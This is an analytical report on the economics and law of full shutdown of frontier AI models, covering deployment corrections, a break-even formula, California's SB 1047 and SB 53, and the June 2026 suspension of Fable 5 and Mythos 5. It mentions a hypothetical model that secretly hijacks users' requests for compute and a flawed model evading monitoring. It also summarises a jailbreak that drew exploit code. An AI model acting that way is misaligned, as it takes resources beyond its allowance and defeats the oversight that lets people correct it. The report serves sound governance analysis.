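# The costs of keeping frontier AI models able to be fully shut down

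## What a full shutdown involves and where its costs fall

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. A full shutdown means stopping all training and operation of a model and of every derivative (a model made by modifying or further training it) that the developer controls. A developer might do this because the model has turned out to have a dangerous ability, criminals have found a way round its safeguards, or a government has ordered it. Lawmakers in California and in the US Congress have proposed requiring developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

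Maintaining the ability to fully shut down a frontier AI model costs money even in years when nobody uses it, and using it costs considerably more. Both costs depend on how many places the model runs in and who controls those places.

### Where a model runs and what has to stop

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, a process called inference. With a hosted model, users send requests over a network while the weights stay on servers operated by the developer or its cloud partners.

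Even so, a single hosted model takes up a lot of hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company runs its Claude models. They are too large for a single chip, so each running copy uses tens of chips or more, and Anthropic uses chips of three different designs. The company sells access through its own API (application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests) and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer the models to their own customers. Other companies build products on all three.

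Refusing new requests is the easy part. The developer closes the API, and everything built on it stops getting answers.

Sessions already under way are harder to stop, especially when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools such as a browser or a payment system. Stopping an agent partway can leave a job half done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any form of rollback. That count includes reverting a stored fact, repairing a half-finished workflow and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest of the three. These are research works, so commercial agents may do better. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that operators treat rollback as a tested procedure, with saved configurations, tool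 versions and routing settings, and that they identify irreversible actions before switching an agent on. An operator without such preparation can stop everything at once and accept some damage from interrupted tasks, or let sessions run to a safe point and accept a longer stop time, the interval between the decision to stop and the moment the model no longer runs anywhere the decision applies.

A full shutdown also has to include copies of the model held by cloud companies. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Amazon Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of a provider's software in accounts that Amazon's own team runs, one per provider in each region. Model providers have no access to those accounts, so a developer that wants the copy stopped has to rely on Amazon to do it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,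 notes that cloud companies may be able to remove a model from use, though the extent depends on contracts and technical permissions.

An ordinary repair gives a rough idea of how long a change takes to reach every platform. Anthropic deployed a fix for a routing bug on 4 September 2025. The fix had reached all of the company's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. An emergency stop should go much faster, because withdrawing a model mostly doesn't require the checks on every kind of hardware that a repair does. Still, the different finishing dates show that each platform has its own deployment process.

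After a developer closes every outside channel, its own staff can still use the model. The US government directive that led to the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A full shutdown goes further and ends internal use for everyone.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests keeping large training runs in specific, known data centres and setting up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then physically cut off the hardware on request. Developers presumably lose some freedom in where they schedule the work. According to the same document, developers cannot decommission systems that other people build on released or leaked weights.

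Providers already have some of this in place. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for an "off-switch" with four parts: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version on notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. All four companies had it only partially. The procedures Ansari lists are mostly advance notices of retirement and escalating penalties for customers who break the rules, which help in routine operations but are of little use in an emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one provider that names full market removal as a last resort but doesn't explain in enough detail what would trigger it or how the company would carry it out.

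### Shutdown as the extreme correction

A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular users; serving only an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, outputs, users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs; shortening the text a model can take in; stopping customers from training their own versions |
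| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes uses; cutting off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model and its data; barring its return until an independent review |

Developers can and do combine these measures. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5, which has the same architecture but fewer of those limits, only to vetted organisations. Milder corrections are less disruptive than a shutdown because most users keep most of the service. This is a large part of why O'Brien and colleagues want a full range of them, since a developer whose only tool is shutdown will probably wait too long to use it.

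Full removal is the only option left when a developer cannot tell which users or functions are safe. In one hypothetical scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but rejects the idea because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

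In another scenario, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down, cancels planned training runs, and keeps earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour. Most plans for keeping the cost of a shutdown low assume that a fallback model, either an older model or a rival one, can take over when the usual model is unavailable, but an older model from the same developer may share the fault.

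### Why developers hesitate

Shutdown breaks the applications that customers have built on the model, and those customers may move to a competitor and stay there. O'Brien and colleagues also list damage to the developer's reputation, and legal claims if its contracts never reserved the right to withdraw the model. They expect developers to become more reluctant to shut models down. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and software firms have used for a year would be harder.

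Later evidence supports the commercial worry, at least as companies describe it to investors. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of revenue losses, business disruption and "significant reputational harm" from government actions such as the June 2026 restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries after such an order. Prospectuses list risks broadly, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of the loss, but it does show that the company regards the loss as material.

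Competition raises these costs. A firm that withdraws a model out of caution loses customers to a less cautious rival, and if open-weight models soon reach the same abilities, the withdrawal may not improve safety much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and wants the whole industry to move together.

O'Brien and colleagues propose several remedies, which affect the losses from a shutdown in different ways. Fallbacks reduce the losses, because less breaks if a customer can switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contract clauses that permit corrections, and exceptions to guaranteed uptime, mostly move losses from the developer to its customers. That should make the developer more willing to act, which is the aim, but it does not reduce the loss to a customer such as a hospital.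 Refunds and service credits move losses back to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to settle those amounts before release, so that the prospect of paying them does not delay a decision.

Their most unusual suggestion is a mutual insurance pool, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The pool would need rules against free riders. It would also need a way to tell a necessary withdrawal from one the company wanted anyway, and nobody seems to have worked that out. How to limit disruption to dependent services during a shutdown is also an open engineering problem, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025).

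### Three costs and who pays them

Standing cost is what people pay to keep shutdown possible, even if it never happens. The developer pays for monitoring, an up-to-date record of where every copy runs, rehearsals, and a security team on duty around the clock with the authority to act. In the hijacking scenario, the trouble starts at 1 a.m., the analysis takes until 5 a.m., and the team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. Cloud companies pay for their side of the procedure.

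Customers also bear some of the cost, which is easy to overlook. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) holds that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". A firm that names human staff as its backup has to employ those people, keep them able to do the work without the AI, and have them practise. A firm that has let the old process lapse has saved on these ongoing costs but will have to spend money later.

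Activation cost is what everyone loses when a shutdown happens. The developer loses revenue. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day. Stopping one model would cost the company less than that, since many customers would switch to another of its models, but a long stoppage could cost more if they left for good. Customers lose working products, and their users lose what those products did for them. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments on the withdrawn model, as Reuel and colleagues point out. Cloud partners lose too. According to Fortune, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and more than half of a record quarterly profit at Amazon came from Anthropic.

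A shutdown triggered by a false alarm costs about as much as a justified one, and the same people bear the cost, but it prevents no harm. False alarms can also cause what O'Brien and colleagues warn of as alert fatigue, where a developer's staff have seen so many that they start to assume the next alert is false too. The paper's proposal is to grade the responses, so that weak evidence triggers a mild measure such as output filtering and only strong evidence triggers a shutdown. But if the developer sets the threshold too high, it may miss a real event.

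### A break-even test

A simple inequality puts these costs together. Keeping the capability is worth the money, on average, if

p(eL − C) > S + fC

where

- p is the yearly chance of an event that calls for shutdown;
- e is the chance that shutdown works in time;
- L is the harm that a successful shutdown avoids;
- C is the cost of one activation;
- f is the yearly number of false alarms that lead to a shutdown;
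- S is the yearly standing cost.

The left side is the average yearly benefit. When an event occurs, the developer incurs C whether or not the shutdown succeeds, but avoids L only if it does. The right side is the average yearly cost when no real event occurs.

As an invented example, suppose S is $50 million, C is $200 million, f is 0.1 (one false alarm in ten years), L is $50 billion and e is 0.5. Then S + fC is $70 million and eL − C is $24.8 billion. Dividing $70 million by $24.8 billion gives a break-even p of about 0.28% a year, or one event in roughly 350 years. The capability pays for itself if the true chance is higher.

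The inputs are guesses, so it helps to see which of them move the answer.

| Change to the invented example | Break-even p per year |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.28% |
| Standing cost doubles to $100 million | 0.48% |
| One false alarm every year | 1.0% |
| Activation cost rises to $2 billion | 1.1% |
| Chance of working in time falls to 0.1 | 1.5% |

A shutdown that usually comes too late weakens the case far more than doubling the standing cost does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that detection and intervention together take less time than the AI system needs to do harm. That time can be very short. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Automatic triggers are the obvious way to respond faster, but they tend to cause more false alarms. With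 the figures above and p at 1%, one extra false alarm per decade costs $20 million a year, so a trigger that adds one is worth accepting if it raises e by more than four percentage points.

The inequality includes everyone's gains and losses, but no single company weighs all of these. Suppose the developer pays all of S and C but expects to bear only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. For the developer, L is then $500 million and the break-even p is 140% a year, which is impossible. On these numbers, the capability is never worth having for the firm, even though it is plainly worth having for society. This is probably the best economic argument for legal requirements or shared insurance, although it depends heavily on how much of the harm the firm would have to pay for.

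For everyday faults, as opposed to catastrophes, withdrawing a system can easily cost more than it saves. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proves that replacing a faulty system with a more reliable but more expensive fallback lowers total loss only if the fallback's extra cost per task is less than the failure losses it prevents per task. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system fails in 5% of tasks, human staff fail in 1%, and each failure costs $1,000. Switching to staff saves $40 per task in failures, but if staff cost an extra $60 per task, the switch loses $20 per task overall. A regulator who counts only incidents will still see an improvement, so C has to include the cost of running the fallback.

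If a developer has good reason to think that training has made a model behave well, the model itself is less likely to cause an emergency. That lowers p, the probability of an emergency, and so reduces the value of being able to shut everything down. Neither falls to zero, because p also covers misuse by people and new techniques that make a released model more capable than it was in testing.

The developer's uncertainty about that trust can matter more than its best guess. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is 90% confident that the model's behaviour is sound, in which case p is 0.01% a year, and sees a 10% chance that training has gone wrong in a way its tests missed, in which case p is 5%. The average is about 0.51%, well above the break-even of 0.28%, so the capability is worth paying for even though the developer thinks it is very likely a waste of money. The developer's confidence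 would have to reach about 95% before the capability was no longer worth its cost.

This calculation assumes that shutdown works equally well in both cases, which may be too optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues list the model evading monitoring among the difficulties, and a model whose training has gone wrong is the most likely to do this. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the bad case only, the expected benefit drops from about $126 million a year to about $51 million, below the $70 million cost. A developer in that position would do better to spend first on methods that do not depend on the model's behaviour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists three: terminating the infrastructure, isolating the network and revoking the system's credentials.

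## The dispute over full shutdown in California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of certain AI models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill, Senate Bill 1047, on 7 February. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time had used, or models likely to perform as well. The legislature rewrote the shutdown clause at least three times, and much of the public argument was about wording it had already replaced.

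### From every copy to the developer's own

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March version of the bill, describes the duty as being able to carry out a full shutdown or "kill switch", a term opponents also used. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". A person meant any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Derivatives included modified copies, unmodified copies and combinations of the model with other software.

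Read literally, SB 1047 required a developer to be able to stop a copy of its model on a stranger's laptop. The drafters probably had the developer's own machines in mind, but the definition of "full shutdown" was not limited to them. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the copies are on servers run by the developer or its partners. But it could determine whether releasing an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) is lawful, because a developer has no reliable way to recall weights once others have them.

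Under the April version, a developer that could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, even after other people had modified the model, could claim a "limited duty exemption" and did not have to be able to shut the model down. A developer that claimed the exemption in good faith but turned out to be wrong could still comply by reporting the error and ceasing to operate the model until the developer met the bill's other requirements. The March version also let courts order a full shutdown, or the deletion of the weights, where there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

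By 5 June the clause was narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reproduces the 5 June wording with the committee's own changes marked. Full shutdown now covered only machines held by the original model's developer or by a company operating a computing cluster. A further paragraph excluded models held under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This seems to describe the standard public licence that comes with an open-weight model. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exclusions insufficient and "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The second complaint was fair, since the licence exclusion takes some work to understand.

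The committee replaced the paragraph entirely. Its new definition of full shutdown listed three things whose operation had to cease: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than the model itself, and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. The new wording was also flawed. The second item did not mention control, and the definition required the end of "any" of the three, so stopping one training run might have counted as a full shutdown.

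The California Legislature corrected both slips in the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at some point between the June hearing and the final votes. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's formal name.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | What cluster operators had to be able to do |
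| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 April | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person", including on rented computers | Carry out a full shutdown in an emergency |
| 5 June | The same, but only where a developer or cluster operator held them, and not under a standard licence | The same |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Any of: training; a covered model; derivatives the developer controls | Shut down resources training or running models that customers administer |
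| Final, August | All of: training; a covered model the developer controls; derivatives the developer controls | Shut down resources training or running models under the customer's control |

The committee narrowed the set of copies but widened the duty by abolishing the limited duty exemption. Every developer of a covered model would need the shutdown capability before training began, however harmless the model turned out to be. The committee also closed a loophole. Earlier versions exempted derivatives from most duties and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a developer could have avoided those duties by copying its model to different hardware.

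### What the final clause left open

The bill's final text does not define "controlled", and it no longer expressly includes computers "remotely provided by agreement" (rented servers), as earlier versions did. Amazon keeps its copies of other companies' models in accounts that those companies cannot enter, so whether a developer controls such a copy would have depended on its contract with Amazon. A developer that wanted to be sure it complied might have had to renegotiate with every cloud company that sold its model. This ongoing cost received little attention in the public debate.

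The final bill also left an odd gap for fine-tuned models, meaning those trained further on additional data. Its definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million did not fit that definition. The June amendments had no dollar figure here, and whoever added it probably meant something else. Developers do a great deal of tuning for less than $10 million, though a court might well have treated those copies as covered anyway.

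The bill also left each developer to decide when it would shut a model down. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol detailing the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, give the state's Attorney General the full version on request, and carry out the protocol as written. Because developers would have been bound by the conditions they chose, they had a reason to choose narrow ones. The bill's only limit on how long a shutdown could take was the word "promptly".

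The bill separately required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control" when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the smallest such cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or nearly twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach the theoretical maximum.

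That wording applied no matter who had trained the model. A customer that rented enough computing capacity to train a covered model, and used it to run a downloaded open-weight model, could therefore have lost access to the machines, even though the original developer had no control over that copy. The duty did not cover smaller rentals or a company's own servers, so the bill would have restored some control over open-weight models only when they were run at large scale on rented hardware.

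This kind of shutdown is probably cheap to maintain, since cloud companies can already cut off customers who don't pay. But it could be expensive to use, because turning off a customer's machines stops everything on them, including work unrelated to the dangerous model. The committee's idea of placing a developer's shutdown capability in hardware addresses the worry about a switch hidden in the model, but it would also stop unrelated work.

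### Disruption to critical infrastructure

A late addition to the bill, absent from the committee's June text, required a developer enacting a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical security, economic security, public health or safety in California.

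The clause required a developer only to consider the problem. The developer did not have to warn a power company or a hospital beforehand, keep a fallback model ready for it, or leave its service running. A full shutdown by definition stops every derivative that the developer controls, so a shutdown that spared one customer would not have been a full one. The clause could still have affected whether a developer chose a full shutdown and how quickly it carried one out.

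To weigh the risk, a developer needs to know which of its customers run critical infrastructure and what they use the model for. It often won't, because many of them buy access through a cloud company or another firm's product. Keeping a usable list would add to the standing cost. Without one, the developer has to guess or find out during the emergency, which lengthens the stop time. In terms of the break-even test, the clause required developers to count all of C, the cost of activation, including the part that falls on third parties. If the counting takes too long, it lowers e, the chance that the shutdown works in time.

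### Whether developers could still release open weights

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, argued that nobody could comply with the shutdown duty after releasing a model's weights. The bill required a control that would halt a model and all its derivatives, but a developer no longer controls a model once a third party has downloaded it. The Alliance said lawmakers needed to explain how the provision could work for open source before passing it. THE Journal reported the argument on 19 August in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

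This objection was right about the April version of the bill, but the legislature had addressed it by the time THE Journal printed it. In June, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill required shutdown only for models that developers control, and that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The objection also describes covered models as those of 10^26 operations "or similar performance", a test that was in the April text but no longer in the bill as amended in June.

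Wiener gave the same answer in public that summer, saying the duty covered only models in a developer's own possession. Zvi Mowshowitz, who published long guides to the bill that year, read it the same way. They were correct about shutdown specifically, and the final text leaves little room for argument.

Other critics had a broader complaint that the amendments to the shutdown clause did not address. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued that lawmakers should regulate the deployment of AI systems, not the release of models, because rules on release would in practice end open publication of the largest models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, wanted the law to regulate harmful applications instead of a general-purpose technology. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman,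 told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

This argument had some merit. The final bill would have barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The rule also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. Because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, the developer of an open-weight model would have had to establish before release that the risk was acceptable without relying on a later shutdown.

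The Assembly committee itself doubted that developers could do this. Its amendments kept the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the smallest covered model's original training. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less computation. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that changes begin with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training. By these figures, someone can start to change a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as was used to train it. The committee responded by letting a state body revise the threshold from 2027.

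### Whether anyone would build on a model with an off-switch

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in an August 2024 essay in Fortune that developers would be more reluctant to write code and collaborate if they feared that the programs they download and build on might disappear. She was concerned about people who had never trained a frontier model, and who would hold back even if no shutdown ever happened.

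Mowshowitz's reading of the clause answers Li's objection about downloads. When Li wrote, the June amendments had already excluded downloaded copies from the developer's duty. A Brookings Institution commentary that September argued more generally that prominent opponents had misrepresented the bill.

The reply is weaker for people who build on hosted models. A start-up that has tuned a model on the developer's own platform would lose its tuned version in a full shutdown, and a firm renting a very large cluster could lose access to its machines. Developers can already withdraw hosted models without such a law, but SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability in working order and to publish, with redactions, the conditions for using it. The published conditions might have reassured some builders. The amendments therefore left a much smaller chilling effect, and neither side seems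 to have measured it, for instance by asking start-ups what they would do differently.

### The burden, and the missing estimate

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, opposed the bill as an excessive burden on developers. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against the June version, warning of "high compliance costs" and requirements that were impractical "if not technically infeasible".

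The Assembly committee replied that the requirements were "not onerous". They applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Wiener also pointed to the $100 million threshold, which is a good answer for most start-ups because they would never have come near it. Under the final bill, firms that modified existing models would take on a developer's duties only if their fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the $10 million minimum would have begun to matter only after the price of computing fell by two thirds.

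Neither side appears to have estimated how much the shutdown duty would cost companies above the threshold. The committee's analysis contains no figure, and neither does the Chamber's letter as the committee quotes it. A company that served one hosted model from its own servers might have spent very little beyond what it already spent on running the service. A company with copies of its model at several cloud companies, and with customers in hospitals and power grids, would have needed the contracts, records and rehearsals described earlier. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior technical officer, though these covered all of a developer's duties, not just shutdown.

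If a violation of the duty caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. Under the invented standing cost of $50 million a year used earlier, a developer considering only the first penalty would have saved money by not complying. The Attorney General could also seek damages and ask a court to order compliance before anything had gone wrong.

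Cluster operators would have faced a penalty of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations. These are small sums for a company that rents out machines on this scale.

Wiener made further concessions on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he had removed a penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists a limit on civil penalties for violations that caused no harm. An executive who signed off on a shutdown system that later failed would have faced less personal legal risk. These changes reduced the legal risk of the shutdown requirement much more than its running cost, because developers would still have had to build the same system.

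### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His reasons, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes, did not include the shutdown duty. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

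The first objection does bear on shutdown, because SB 1047 would not have required a developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. The committee recognized part of this problem in June 2024, when it wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm. Its amendments let the regulator change the computing-power threshold but not the $100 million training-cost threshold. Lowering both would have covered more dangerous models, but it would also have imposed the ongoing cost of maintaining a shutdown capability on companies less able to pay it.

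Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on transparency. In July 2025 the committee and Wiener agreed on an amendment under which large developers would disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident, but would not be required to have that ability. The amendment also left out models that the developer does not control, on the ground that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance", which had been a major point of dispute the year before.

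The shutdown disclosure was also dropped. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists many cuts made to answer opponents, including simpler disclosure requirements, and its account of what developers must publish does not include the shutdown item. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Steptoe notes that the new law is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have mandated a "kill switch" for certain AI.

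The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to say whether they can, and it places no shutdown duty on cluster operators. Its closest provision requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that includes a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a risk it can avoid by leaving the procedure out.

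## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled them for every customer worldwide that evening. Some organisations got permission to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

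### Three days on the market

The vetted organisations that received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions, were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Fortune (2026) reported that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.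 Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, without success. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

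### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Freifeld (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or that the models would be diverted to them. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

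An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 lends this some support. The company says the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A small flaw in those safeguards could therefore justify a pause that the same flaw in a weaker model would not.

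Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first maintained that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source in another Axios report said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

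Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

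More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

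Those tests are good evidence about the technique Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what a related technique might have made possible. On that question, Anthropic has to rely on nobody having found a universal jailbreak. It isn't clear that the government had looked into this either. Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had also had a chance to object before the release. One source close to Anthropic said officials had approved it, and another said only that they had not objected.

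On the public evidence, the order looks more like a false alarm than a necessary stop, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. If so, it would count toward f, the yearly number of false alarms in the break-even test.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped the models for everyone

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking other countries' internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

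Anthropic had some control over who could use its models. Axios reported that it was already keeping foreign adversaries out, and a source close to the company said it had revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls. But it could not reliably verify a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

Many requests come through a company's internal tools, products with the model built in, or agents, rather than from a person logging in, and the National Law Review article points out that export rules can apply to all of these. Anthropic may know which company holds the account without knowing which employee typed the question. That is probably why it had to withdraw Mythos 5 too, even though it knew every organisation that used the model. Those organisations employ foreign nationals, and so does Anthropic. Criminal charges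 were possible, so letting one foreign user through by mistake could have been worse for Anthropic than turning away every American.

Two weeks later, the government allowed a partial return under a test that Anthropic could apply. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. An approved list is one of the milder deployment corrections, and Anthropic had been running one for Mythos 5 since its release. Under the letter, Anthropic no longer had to sort people within each organisation.

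Invented figures can illustrate what a nationality check built in advance would be worth. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day more than its fallback would, and 40% of this comes from users who can prove they are American. A working check would save $8 million a day, or $144 million over an 18-day suspension. If such an order came once in ten years, the check would be worth about $14 million a year. The real value would be lower, since some users would refuse to send a passport and business customers would have to vouch for their own staff. The check would also be useless in any emergency unrelated to nationality.

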